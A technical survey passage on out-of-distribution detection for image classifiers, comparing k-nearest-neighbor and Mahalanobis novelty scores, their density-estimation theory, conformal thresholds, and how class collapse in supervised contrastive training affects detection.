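*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) keeps the k-NN score but changes how the network is trained, because the nearest and farthest of a set of random points become almost equally distant as the number of dimensions grows. In the paper's example, 50,000 points are spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds ten of them needs sides of (10/50,000)^(1/2048), or about 0.996, so the "neighborhood" covers nearly the whole range of every feature.

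Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN) lets each class use only its most relevant features. An ordinary logit multiplies each entry of the embedding by the matching class weight and adds up all the products. SNN adds up only the s largest products. If the products for "dog" are 3, 1, −0.5 and 0.2 and s is 2, the logit is 4 instead of 3.7. The network learns to classify with these shorter sums, which takes no extra training compute. At test time, despite the method's name, the detector computes the usual k-NN distance on the whole normalized embedding.

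With a DenseNet, another standard image network, and CIFAR-100 as the known data, SNN lowered the k-NN score's FPR95 from 47.21% to 31.25% and raised its AUROC from 85.27% to 90.76%. Keeping a quarter of the features worked best, and keeping only 5% made detection worse. The choice of features also mattered, as training with a random quarter gave an FPR95 of 42.21% and the least relevant quarter gave 63.96%.

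The gain was smaller on near-OOD data. With CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 novel, FPR95 fell from 58.34% to 50.10%, hardly better than the energy score's 50.64% on an ordinarily trained network. The results support the training method more than the explanation. Points scattered evenly in a cube are a poor model of trained embeddings, which vary mostly along a few directions. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's network, for example, nine directions were enough for classification.

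### Attaching a significance level

A cutoff that accepts 95% of known images doesn't show how strong the evidence is that a particular image is novel. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) computes a p-value for each image that a k-NN detector flags. An ordinary test would give p-values that are too small, because the detector chose the image for being far from its neighbors. Selective inference, a family of statistical methods, corrects for this selection.

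For images, the detector can find the neighbors in the feature space of a pretrained network, but the test then compares the flagged image's average pixel value with that of its neighbors. This simplifies the statistics, but an unfamiliar object could lie far from the known images in feature space and still not reach significance if it is as bright overall as they are.

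## Why use neighbor distances instead of fitting a Gaussian?

The Mahalanobis distance from a Gaussian fit and the k-NN score both measure how sparse the known data are around a new embedding. The Gaussian fit assumes that the training embeddings form an ellipsoidal cloud, so it needs only a mean and a covariance matrix. The k-NN score has to store the embeddings, but it assumes no shape, so it should do better when they do not form such a cloud.

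### How a Gaussian can mislead

Under a fitted Gaussian, an empty region can look more typical than any of the data. For example, six known points on a line at −1.1, −1, −0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1.1 have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 0 at the midpoint, where there are no data, and 0.99 at the point 1. With k = 2, the neighbor distance is 0.9 at the midpoint and 0.1 at the point 1, so the midpoint is ranked as more novel, as it should be.

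Fitting a separate mean to each labeled class solves the problem if each lobe is a class. With one mean at −1, another at +1 and a shared variance of 0.0067, the midpoint's squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearer mean is about 150. Labels don't help if a single class has two lobes. For example, the "dog" images might include close-ups of faces and distant shots of dogs running, and the class mean would then fall in the gap between them.

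*Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019) gives a two-dimensional example in which normal points form a ring and two anomalies lie in its empty center. Nearest-neighbor detectors find these anomalies easily. The paper also shows that these detectors can fail when one group of normal points is tightly packed and another is loose. An anomaly just outside the tight group can then be closer to its neighbors than the loose points are to theirs, so the k-NN score misses it.

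Normalizing the embeddings makes a single Gaussian safer than the line example suggests. In the earlier example with training embeddings on a circle at 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 and 100 degrees, the mean lies inside the circle, on the straight line between the two clusters. A test point at 50 degrees is on the circle, outside that line, and so is displaced from the mean in a direction in which the training points hardly vary. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 34, while no training point scores above 2.8. But a single Gaussian fails with three tight clusters at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The mean is then at the center and the variance is equal in every direction, so every point on the circle scores about 2, whether it lies in a cluster or in a gap.

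In a 512-dimensional embedding, ten tight classes vary along at most nine directions, and a novel image can stand out along any of the others. This may help explain why a single Gaussian worked well for SSD on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian has more trouble detecting a novel image that falls between the classes, within those nine directions.

### Do trained embeddings look Gaussian?

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian. Sun and colleagues checked this with the Henze-Zirkler test, and every class failed at the 5% significance level. This is weak evidence against the score, because the test doesn't measure how much harm the false assumption does. With thousands of images, the test can reject a Gaussian because of departures too small to affect detection. Normalized embeddings can also never be exactly Gaussian, because they all lie on the surface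 of a sphere.

A Mahalanobis detector with class labels usually fits one mean per class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, which assumes that every class has the same spread. Müller and Hein tested this assumption on large pretrained image models by measuring how far each class's variance deviates from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. The deviation was 0.26 for a SwinV2 model and 0.24 for a DeiT3 model, compared with 0.05 for a vision transformer on which the Mahalanobis score was already known to work well. The SwinV2 and DeiT3 features also had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning that extreme values were more common.

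Dividing the embeddings by their length brought SwinV2 and DeiT3 closer to the Gaussian assumption. The deviation fell to 0.12 for SwinV2 and 0.15 for DeiT3, and the tails became lighter. For the third model, the deviation stayed at 0.05 and normalization did not improve detection. How well the Gaussian assumption holds therefore depends on both the network and how its features are prepared.

### From a distance to a density

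The k-NN score can be converted into an estimate of probability density. Suppose the k-th nearest training embedding lies at distance r from a new embedding z. A ball of radius r around z then contains k of the n training embeddings, a share of k/n. The embeddings lie on the surface of a unit sphere in m dimensions, and this surface has m − 1 dimensions. For small r, the part of it inside the ball has an area of about c r^(m−1), where c is a constant that depends only on m. Density is probability divided by area, so the estimate is

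p(z) ≈ k / (c n r^(m−1)).

On a circle, m is 2 and the ball covers an arc of length about 2r, so c is 2. In the six-point example with k = 2, the test point at 6 degrees has r = 0.07 and an estimated density of 2 / (2 × 6 × 0.07), or 2.4. The point at 50 degrees has r = 0.68 and an estimated density of 0.24.

The estimated density always falls as the neighbor distance r grows, so flagging points with a large r is the same as flagging points with a low estimated density. The detector doesn't need to compute c. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, use k − 1 in place of k to remove a small bias, which does not change how the points are ranked.

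A Gaussian's density falls as the Mahalanobis distance from its mean grows, so Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors both flag regions of low density. They differ only in how they estimate that density.

### What Theorem 6.1 proves

Sun and colleagues use this density estimate to justify the k-NN score in their Theorem 6.1. They suppose that a share ε of test inputs is novel. If p(z) is the density of known embeddings and q(z) the density of novel ones, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input at z is known:

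P(known | z) = (1 − ε) p(z) / [(1 − ε) p(z) + ε q(z)].

The ideal detector accepts an input when this probability is at least some chosen level β. It needs q(z), which nobody knows in advance. Sun and colleagues assume that novel embeddings are spread evenly, with a constant density c₀, over the region where p(z) is below a threshold t, and that none occur elsewhere. They set

t = β ε c₀ / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)].

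Where p(z) is at least t, there are no novel inputs, so the probability is 1 and the detector accepts. Where p(z) is below t, putting c₀ into Bayes' rule gives a probability below β, so the detector rejects. The ideal rule is therefore to accept when p(z) ≥ t. Replacing p(z) with the neighbor estimate turns this into a cutoff on distance:

r ≤ [k / (c n t)]^(1/(m−1)).

For example, let half of the test inputs be novel (ε = 0.5), with β = 0.8 and c₀ = 0.2. Then t is 0.8. In the six-point example, the cutoff on r is 2 / (2 × 6 × 0.8), or 0.21. The detector accepts the point at 6 degrees and rejects the one at 50.

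Using the theorem's threshold to define the region assumed to contain novel data is mostly a convenience, though it makes the argument look circular. If novel data instead filled the region where p(z) is below some other value s, the ideal rule would reject inputs whose density is below the smaller of s and t, which is still a cutoff on density and so on neighbor distance.

The assumption that novel data is spread evenly matters far more. Suppose the known density is 1.0 at one spot and 0.5 at another, while the novel density is 2.0 at the first and 0.1 at the second. If half of the test inputs are novel, an input at the first spot is known with probability 0.33 and one at the second with probability 0.83. Ranking them by known density alone gives the opposite order. This happens when near-OOD images cluster close to a known class, as CIFAR-100's pickup trucks do around CIFAR-10's trucks.

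The theorem also gives no reason to prefer neighbors to a Gaussian. It shows that the k-NN rule matches the Bayes rule computed from the *estimated* density, and the same proof works for a Gaussian estimate. Any advantage for neighbors must come from a more accurate density estimate.

### The cost of many dimensions

For accuracy, Sun and colleagues rely on a result by Zhao and Lai, who assume that the density changes smoothly and stays above some positive minimum wherever the data occur. With data in d dimensions, the average error of the estimate is then at most a constant times

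(k/n)^(1/d) + 1/√k.

The first term arises because the estimate averages the density over the whole ball, so this term grows with the ball's size. The second comes from randomness in which training points fall nearby. It is 0.14 when k = 50 and shrinks only if k grows along with the data.

For CIFAR-10, k is 50, n is 50,000 and the sphere's surface has 511 dimensions. The first term is then 0.001^(1/511), or 0.99. Halving it at the same k would take 2^511 times as many images, a number with 154 digits. The guarantee would mean much more if the embeddings occupied fewer dimensions:

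| Dimensions the data occupy | First term, k = 50, n = 50,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.87 |
| 511 | 0.99 |

Zhao and Lai also prove that no density estimator can do much better in the worst case under the same assumptions, so the difficulty is not specific to neighbor distances. A Gaussian fit avoids it only by assuming the density is Gaussian.

The density estimate is also biased at the edges of the data, which the average error doesn't show. Suppose known data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with density 1. At the point 0, a ball of radius r covers the interval from −r to r, but only the right half contains data, so the estimate is about 0.5 however many samples there are. Zhao and Lai prove that the largest error cannot shrink to zero when the edges of the data are unknown. A novelty detector makes its hardest decisions at those edges,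 where this bias makes ordinary known images look more unusual than they are.

### Guarantees for the distance itself

Gu and colleagues' approach is more useful for novelty detection because they study the neighbor distance directly instead of the density. The distance from any point z to its k-th nearest neighbor estimates the radius of the smallest ball around z that contains a share p = k/n of the known distribution.

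For any single point, this estimate is reliable in any number of dimensions. Zhao and Lai note that the true share of the distribution inside the ball follows a beta distribution that depends only on k and n. With k = 50 and n = 50,000, that share averages 0.1% with a standard deviation of about 0.014%. The k-NN score therefore measures how far we must go from an image to find about 0.1% of the known data, even when it estimates the exact density poorly.

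Gu and colleagues prove a stronger bound that holds for every point at once, including future test images. Its error goes to zero when the number of dimensions is small compared with the number of samples, a much milder condition than the density result requires. The bound is still loose for CIFAR-10. With 50,000 embeddings in 512 dimensions, at 95% confidence, it allows a ball meant to hold 0.1% of the data to hold almost half of it. If the guarantee needs to cover only the sampled points, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

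The distance to the k-th nearest neighbor separates normal points from anomalies if the anomalies are far enough from the normal data. Suppose a ball of radius r around any normal point contains at least a fraction a·r^b of the normal data. The exponent b is the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of dimensions the data occupy. If the data lie on a smooth two-dimensional surface inside a 512-dimensional space, b is 2. If all n training points are normal, a normal point's k-th neighbor is within about (k/(n·a))^(1/b). Any anomaly farther than this from all the normal data scores higher than every normal point.

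With a = 10 and k/n = 0.001, the required gap is 0.01 when b = 2 and 0.40 when b = 10. A gap of 0.40 is large on a sphere where points are at most 2 apart. If the training set contains anomalies, k/n also has to exceed their share, because otherwise all k nearest neighbors of an anomaly in a tight clump could be other anomalies in that clump.

This is a better justification than Theorem 6.1 because it assumes nothing about how anomalies are distributed beyond the gap. But it requires a gap, and near-OOD images may not leave one. The intrinsic dimension of contrastive embeddings also has to be measured. Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that nine directions were enough to classify CIFAR-10 suggests it is small, although the other 503 directions still carried information about novelty.

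Gu and colleagues also compared detectors on more than 20,000 synthetic benchmark datasets. They counted a detector as failing on a dataset when its AUROC did not pass a strict significance test. Neighbor distances had a small advantage. The average neighbor distance failed on 56.5% of the datasets and the k-th neighbor distance on 58.3%, compared with 61.9% for a mixture of Gaussians.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

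Sun and colleagues tested both scores on both kinds of training with a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 as the known data. The figures are FPR95 in percent, averaged over five novel datasets:

| Training | Mahalanobis | k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 37.94 | 29.15 |
| SupCon | 16.52 (SSD+) | 11.07 (KNN+) |

Switching from Mahalanobis to k-NN lowered FPR95 by 8.8 points on the cross-entropy network and by 5.5 points on the SupCon network. Switching from cross-entropy to SupCon lowered it by 21.4 points with Mahalanobis and 18.1 with k-NN. Changing the training loss therefore lowered FPR95 two to four times as much as changing the score.

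The comparison of training methods is uneven, however, because Sun and colleagues trained the SupCon network for 500 passes through the data and the cross-entropy network for 100, with different learning rates. It is unclear from the table how much of the gain comes from the contrastive loss and how much from longer training. The comparison of scores is cleaner because the two scores in each row use the same network.

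Even there, the averages hide a mixed picture. On the cross-entropy network, Mahalanobis had the lower FPR95 on three of the five novel datasets:

| Novel data | Mahalanobis | k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.24 | 27.97 |
| LSUN (scenes, cropped) | 67.73 | 18.50 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.02 | 24.68 |
| Textures | 23.21 | 26.74 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83.50 | 47.84 |

k-NN won on average because it never did very badly, while Mahalanobis nearly failed on Places365. Part of the difference may also come from normalization. Sun and colleagues normalized the embeddings for k-NN, but Müller and Hein knew of no earlier work that had done so for a Mahalanobis score on an ordinary classifier.

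On the SupCon network, where SSD+ also uses normalized embeddings, k-NN was better on every dataset except SVHN. It also did better on four harder sets, including CIFAR-100, where its FPR95 was 38.83% versus 45.50% for SSD+. Results on DenseNet-101 were similar, with an FPR95 of 12.16% for KNN+ and 16.21% for SSD+ on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the FPR95 gap was 6.2 points, but AUROC differed by only 0.7 points (89.63% and 88.97%).

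The number of Gaussians in the SSD+ baseline is unclear. Sun and colleagues describe SSD+ as fitting a Gaussian to each class, but Sehwag and colleagues used one cluster for all classes. These versions can behave very differently, as the example with three clusters shows.

### Comparing against a background

The best replies from the Gaussian side keep the assumption and repair the score. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit the usual class Gaussians with a shared covariance, then fit one more Gaussian to all the training data without labels. Their *relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts the distance to this background:

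RMD(z) = min over classes of MD_c(z) − MD₀(z),

where MD_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c and MD₀ is the squared distance to the overall mean, using the overall covariance.

The subtraction helps when all classes have the same distribution along many directions. Suppose an embedding has 512 directions, each with variance 1 within a class. Two classes have means of −5 and +5 along the first direction and identical means along the other 511. For a novel image at 0 along the first direction, that direction adds 25 to the squared distance from either class mean. The other 511 add about 511 for any image, known or novel, with a standard deviation of 32, which is larger than the signal of 25.

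The background Gaussian has nearly the same mean and variance as the classes along those 511 directions, so their contributions cancel. Along the first direction, the background has a variance of 26. The novel image scores 25 − 0 = 25 and a known image at +5 scores 0 − 25/26, about −1, so the two are now easy to separate. When Ren and colleagues simulated such data, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83.13% and the relative version had 100%.

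Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network with CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 novel. Novel images were farther than known images from the class means along the 120 directions with the highest variance, but about as far along the rest, which still contributed much of the total distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the opposite for SVHN, where the low-variance directions were the useful ones. The results probably differ because SVHN is far-OOD and the CIFAR pair is near-OOD. Ren and colleagues designed their score for near-OOD data, and it may discard useful evidence on far-OOD data, because an image ten standard deviations out along a shared direction adds 100 to both distances, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

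On networks trained from scratch, the relative distance was better than both plain Mahalanobis and the maximum softmax probability (AUROC in percent):

| Known data, novel data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Genomics benchmark | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |

Much of the gain on these tasks only brings Mahalanobis up to the level of the simplest baseline, and the gain can also disappear. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, plain Mahalanobis reached 94.42% on CIFAR-10 and the relative version reached 93.09%. They attribute this to fine-tuning, which removes most of the features that do not distinguish the classes and so leaves little for the subtraction to cancel.

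In one of their experiments, subtracting a background model helped more than replacing the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a neural network that can fit densities of many shapes instead of assuming one. With CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 novel, the flow reached 76.10% on its own and 78.34% after they subtracted a background flow. The Gaussians reached 74.91% on their own and 81.01% with a background subtracted.

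Relative Mahalanobis can also be written as a likelihood ratio, the density under the nearest class divided by the density under the background. It replaces Theorem 6.1's assumption that novel data are spread evenly with the assumption that they are distributed like the known data as a whole. This is more realistic for near-OOD images, and the plain k-NN score has no equivalent background term.

### Better covariance, and distances to every class

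Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ score normalizes the embeddings before fitting the class means and shared covariance. They compared it with k-NN on eight networks, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and six novel datasets. The average FPR95 was 52.52% for plain Mahalanobis, 50.86% for k-NN and 44.13% for Mahalanobis++. k-NN beat Mahalanobis++ on only one network, a ResNet-34, by less than 0.1 points. Neighbor distances therefore had only a small advantage over a plain Gaussian in this test, and normalization reversed it. Mahalanobis++ also did better on ImageNet, averaging 34.9% over 44 models compared with 48.9% for k-NN.

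Most of these networks were trained with other losses, so the comparison does not settle the question for contrastive training. Normalization also removes only the easiest part of the Gaussian's disadvantage. A class with two lobes still has both after normalization, so a single Gaussian still fits it poorly.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead. It confirms that plain Mahalanobis distance performs poorly on near-OOD images with a ResNet-18, and reports that the adjustment improves both plain and relative Mahalanobis distance.

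The recent *MahaVar* score extends Mahalanobis++ with the variance of an image's distances to all the classes, which the k-NN score cannot use when all k neighbors come from one class. A known image is usually close to one class and far from the rest, with distances such as 1, 20, 20 and 20, which have a variance of 68. A novel image might have distances of 15, 20, 20 and 20, with a variance of 5. The paper reports that MahaVar improves on the earlier Mahalanobis scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and gives the best results of all tested detectors on the last two.

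### When the two scores agree

The choice of score matters less as classes become tighter. *MahaVar* uses a relaxed form of *neural collapse*, the tendency of a classifier's features to gather around their class means late in training. It assumes that each class's embeddings lie within a distance ε of the class mean. Let D be the distance from a new embedding z to the nearest class mean. By the triangle inequality, all the training embeddings of that class are within D + ε of z, and no training embedding of any class is closer than D − ε. So if that class has at least k training embeddings, the k-NN score lies between D − ε and D + ε.

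As each class collapses to its mean (ε → 0), the k-NN score becomes D, the distance to the nearest class mean. A Mahalanobis score with one mean per class and equal variance σ² in every direction is D²/σ², which ranks images in the same order. In this limit, the two detectors make identical decisions if their thresholds accept the same share of known images.

The Mahalanobis and k-NN scores agree only if the classes shrink evenly in all directions and the Gaussian fit uses a separate mean for each class. If the variance is much smaller along some directions than others, the Mahalanobis distance still gives those directions more weight, while the k-NN score treats all directions alike. A single Gaussian fitted to all the data can fail to distinguish a cluster from a gap however tight the clusters become, as with the three clusters on the circle.

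Sun and colleagues' results fit this account, since the gap between the scores was smaller on the SupCon embeddings than on the cross-entropy ones. They also chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which is far smaller than a class of 5,000 images, as the argument requires. Similarly, in Bergman and colleagues' one-class test, a single center did almost as well as all the training embeddings.

### A threshold with a guarantee

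k-NN computes its score without assuming a distribution, but the threshold can have a *distribution-free guarantee* with any score, including a Gaussian one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching guarantees to a model's outputs, provides this guarantee using a calibration set like SSD's. The designer sorts the novelty scores of n known images not used in training. To accept at least a share 1 − α of known images, the designer sets the cutoff to the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

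With 99 images and α = 0.05, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. A new known image is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the sorted scores, so it falls at or below the cutoff with probability at least 95%. This requires the new image and the calibration images to be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. Changing the camera after calibration would break the guarantee.

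The argument holds whatever the score measures. A detector that assigned every image a random score would also accept 95% of known images, but it would accept 95% of novel ones too. The guarantee therefore limits only false alarms. How much novel data the detector catches depends entirely on how well the score separates known images from novel ones.

Alkhatib and Tay (2026), in *Contrastive Conformal Sets*, apply the method to contrastive embeddings. They build a region around an anchor image's embedding that contains the anchor's positives with a guaranteed probability. They then adjust the region's shape, with a separate scale and exponent for each dimension, to exclude as many negatives as possible, though this exclusion is not guaranteed.

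The guarantee also covers only the positives used for calibration. If these are altered copies or other stand-ins that share the anchor's true class 90% of the time, a 95% guarantee for them falls to 94.4% (1 − 0.05/0.9) for images of the same class.

The guarantee is also an average over all known images, so some classes can receive far more false alarms than others. Müller and Hein set the threshold of a Mahalanobis detector to accept 95% of ImageNet test images, both with and without normalization. The rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes without normalization and from 728 with it (Mahalanobis++).

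## Do class labels and tight clusters reveal novelty or hide it?

A detector can flag a novel image only if the encoder places it away from the known ones, whichever distance the score uses. Training with class labels helps by forming tight clusters with empty space between them. It can also hurt, because it teaches the network to ignore properties that do not separate the known classes, and a novel image may differ from the known ones only in those properties.

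Suppose a network learns to distinguish dogs from cats using only snout length, and places dogs at 1 and cats at −1. An animal with a middling snout lands at 0, far from both clusters, so it is easy to flag as novel. But a fox has a doglike snout and lands at 1, among the dogs. If the network also kept coat color, the fox could land away from the dogs. However, dogs vary in color too, so their cluster would widen, and an ordinary dog with a rare coat could look novel.

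### One point per class

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out where SupCon training would end if the encoder could place the training images anywhere on the sphere. They assumed that every class has the same number of training images and that the number of classes, K, is at most one more than the number of dimensions. The loss then reaches its minimum only when all training images of a class share one point and the K points form a regular simplex, meaning that they are all equally far apart and average to zero. Two such points lie at opposite ends of the sphere, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.

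The angle between classes follows from these conditions. Let c be the cosine between any two of the K class points ζ₁, …, ζ_K. The points are unit vectors that sum to zero, so

0 = ‖ζ₁ + … + ζ_K‖² = K + K(K − 1)c, which gives c = −1/(K − 1).

The angle is 96.4 degrees with 10 classes and 90.6 degrees with 100. The best arrangement for a single batch depends on how many images of each class it contains, but the simplex minimizes the sum of the losses over all possible batches. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that the minimum of another supervised contrastive loss has the same shape.

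Graf and colleagues proved that when embeddings cannot exceed a fixed length, cross-entropy reaches its minimum at the same simplex as SupCon, with each class's weight vector pointing at that class's point. This fits the neural collapse that researchers had already observed in classifiers trained long after they fit every training image. In theory, then, the two losses have the same optimal arrangement, so any difference in novelty detection must come from how training approaches it or from the projection head that SupCon normally uses.

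Graf and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to see how close real encoders come to minimizing each loss. SupCon produced tighter classes than cross-entropy, with class means closer to a simplex, but neither loss quite reached its minimum. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet cannot fully reach the simplex because its embeddings contain no negative numbers. Two such vectors can be at most 90 degrees apart, and the simplex requires 96.4.

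The detectors in earlier sections are further from the theorem's assumptions. Graf and colleagues computed the loss directly on the encoder's output, whereas KNN+ and SSD+ train through a projection head and then discard it. The layer they score therefore need not collapse even if the head's output does. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a head with 128 outputs cannot form the simplex because 128 dimensions allow at most 129 equally spaced classes.

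The theorem also covers only the training images. Collapse makes the known data compact, but the loss does not determine where a novel image goes. For example, two ideal encoders for ten classes can place every training image identically, and so have the same minimal loss, but place a fox differently. One could send it to the dog point, where its k-NN score is 0, and the other could send it halfway between the dog and cat points on the sphere, where its score is 0.82.

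### What a collapsed class loses

A collapsed class has lost every difference between its members. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, measured this loss by training encoders on broad labels, freezing them, and then training a linear classifier to recognize the narrower classes inside each broad one. For CIFAR-10, the broad labels were "animal" and "vehicle". The figures are accuracy in percent on the narrow classes:

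| Dataset and number of broad classes | SupCon | No labels | SupCon with spread term | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 51.8 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 58.7 | 65.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 67 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 45.8 | 49.6 |

A completely collapsed encoder could tell only animals from vehicles, so it could guess the right class for at most about 20% of CIFAR-10 images. SupCon reached 51.8%, which shows that its collapse was partial, but it still scored about 26 points lower than training without labels. The drop was much smaller with 20 or 67 broad classes, which Chen, Fu and colleagues explain by noting that collapse is easier with fewer classes.

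Their first remedy is a spread term, which they mix with a version of SupCon:

L = (1 − α) L_sup + α L_spread, where L_spread = −log [ exp(z·z′/τ) / Σ_{p∈P} exp(z·z_p/τ) ].

Here z′ is an altered copy of the anchor z, and P is the set of images in the anchor's class. The term pulls the anchor towards its copy and pushes it away from the other images in its class. On CIFAR-10, a low α left the classes collapsed, a narrow middle range spread them out, and a high α broke up the class clusters and spread the embeddings evenly over the sphere.

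Spreading the images within a class does not by itself put similar ones near each other, because the loss does not change if a cat and a horse inside the "animal" class trade places. Data augmentation provides much of this grouping, and removing it lowered performance by 35.4 points. The full method adds a second embedding from an autoencoder trained to preserve differences within each class. Averaged over five datasets, the full method beat SupCon by 11.1 points, of which the spread term contributed 7.3.

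In these experiments, Chen, Fu and colleagues changed the training and measured its effect on transfer to narrower classes, but they did not test novelty detection. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) does not test it either. It derives how much the embeddings vary within and between classes at the minimum of the loss, and gives training settings that keep the variation within classes above zero. Its measurements on synthetic and real data match the predicted variances.

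There is some evidence that extra detail also helps detection. On ImageNet-30, labeled CSI, which trains the network to encode orientation as well as class, beat cross-entropy far more consistently than SupCon did. However, the spread term may hurt detection, because pushing a class's images apart fills some of the empty space that makes novel images detectable.

### The same score with and without labels

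If labels make a network discard evidence of novelty, an encoder trained without them should sometimes detect it better. Sehwag and colleagues tested this by giving a cross-entropy network the same training budget as SSD and scoring both with Mahalanobis distance. Of the 23 dataset pairs in their main comparison, SSD was better on 15, worse on five and equal on three. Some of the results, as AUROC in percent, are:

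| Known data | Novel data | SSD, no labels | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 82.9 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blobs (computer-generated shapes) | 98.1 | 57.3 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.8 | 84.0 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 45.2 | 75.5 |

Sehwag and colleagues gave the supervised baseline an advantage by reporting its best result from several numbers of clusters or from the true class labels, while SSD always used one cluster. Even so, when CIFAR-100 was the known set, the baseline came close to chance on CIFAR-10 images and on simple blobs.

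That near-failure does not show that labels removed the evidence. The same cross-entropy network did much better with a different score. These are the results with CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 novel:

| Training | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 55.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Maximum softmax probability | 78.0 |
| NT-Xent, no labels | Mahalanobis | 69.6 |
| SupCon | Mahalanobis | 72.1 |
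| SupCon | Maximum softmax probability, small added classifier | 78.3 |

The softmax score uses only the logits, which the network computes from its embeddings, so the embeddings must contain enough evidence to reach 78.0%. The Mahalanobis score did not capture that evidence. Ren and colleagues' relative distance supports this reading, since subtracting the distance to a background Gaussian raised AUROC by about six points on the same dataset pair without any change to the network. Training with labels through SupCon also improved the Mahalanobis result slightly, by 2.5 points, or by 1.4 points if we use the 71.0% that an appendix table gives for SupCon. The 14-point deficit therefore comes from combining cross-entropy training with Mahalanobis distance, not from labels in general.

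In a second experiment, Sehwag and colleagues changed only how detailed the labels were. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five groups, and then into two, and trained supervised detectors on the merged labels. With CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the supervised detectors became significantly worse, while SSD was unaffected because it uses no labels. This agrees with the transfer results of Chen, Fu and colleagues, in which a network trained on two broad labels lost the most detail. However, Sehwag and colleagues merged classes by their order in the dataset, so one group could hold airplanes, birds and cats, and a network may learn worse features from such groups than from natural broad classes.

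### Is the ImageNet-O reversal real?

ImageNet-O contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet confidently assigned them to a known class. In the main comparison, SSD scored below chance on these images but the supervised network did not, the opposite of the CIFAR-100 result.

Swapped columns in one of the SSD paper's tables could explain this reversal. The paper's appendix repeats four of the five ImageNet comparisons. For house numbers, textures and blobs, it gives the same scores as the main table but with the two methods swapped, apart from a 0.3-point difference in one texture score. The fourth comparison is a tie at 100%. ImageNet-O appears only in the main table. If the appendix has the columns in the right order, SSD scored 75.5% on ImageNet-O and the supervised network scored 45.2%, so there is no reversal.

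The way ImageNet-O was built makes this more plausible, because its images were chosen to fool networks like a supervised ResNet-50. But it doesn't prove it, since a Mahalanobis score can succeed where softmax confidence fails.

If the main table is correct, the number of classes may explain the result. ImageNet's labels separate a thousand categories, many of them similar breeds of dog or species of bird, so a supervised network has to keep more detail than one trained on a hundred classes. The merged-label experiment supports the idea that finer labels help, but no one has tested whether they explain this result. The ImageNet-O comparison is weak evidence for either side until someone repeats it.

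### When all the known images belong to one class

With a single known class, pulling every image together can make the network map all inputs to one point, the failure known from Deep SVDD. Ordinary contrastive training avoids this by pushing images apart, but Sohn and colleagues argue that it pushes them too far, for two reasons. First, every negative belongs to the same class as the anchor, which they call *class collision*, so the loss separates images that should stay together for detection. Second, as the number of negatives grows, the loss favors a perfectly even spread over the sphere, where an outlier always has known images nearby.

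The second claim needs some care in high dimensions. If 5,000 points are scattered evenly on a unit sphere in 128 dimensions, a random new point would typically be about 1.2 from its nearest neighbor, where the maximum distance is 2. An outlier would therefore not be close to any known image, but a new image of a known kind that lands at random would be just as far away. Because an even spread has the same density everywhere, neither neighbor distance nor a density estimate can tell the two apart.

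Sohn and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to add rotated copies as negatives, as CSI does. The other is to use smaller batches, which give each anchor fewer negatives, so the representations spread less evenly. They tried batches of 8 to 512 images on CIFAR-10 and found 32 best, whereas contrastive training for ordinary classification benefits from very large batches. Batches below 16 were too small for the network to learn useful features.

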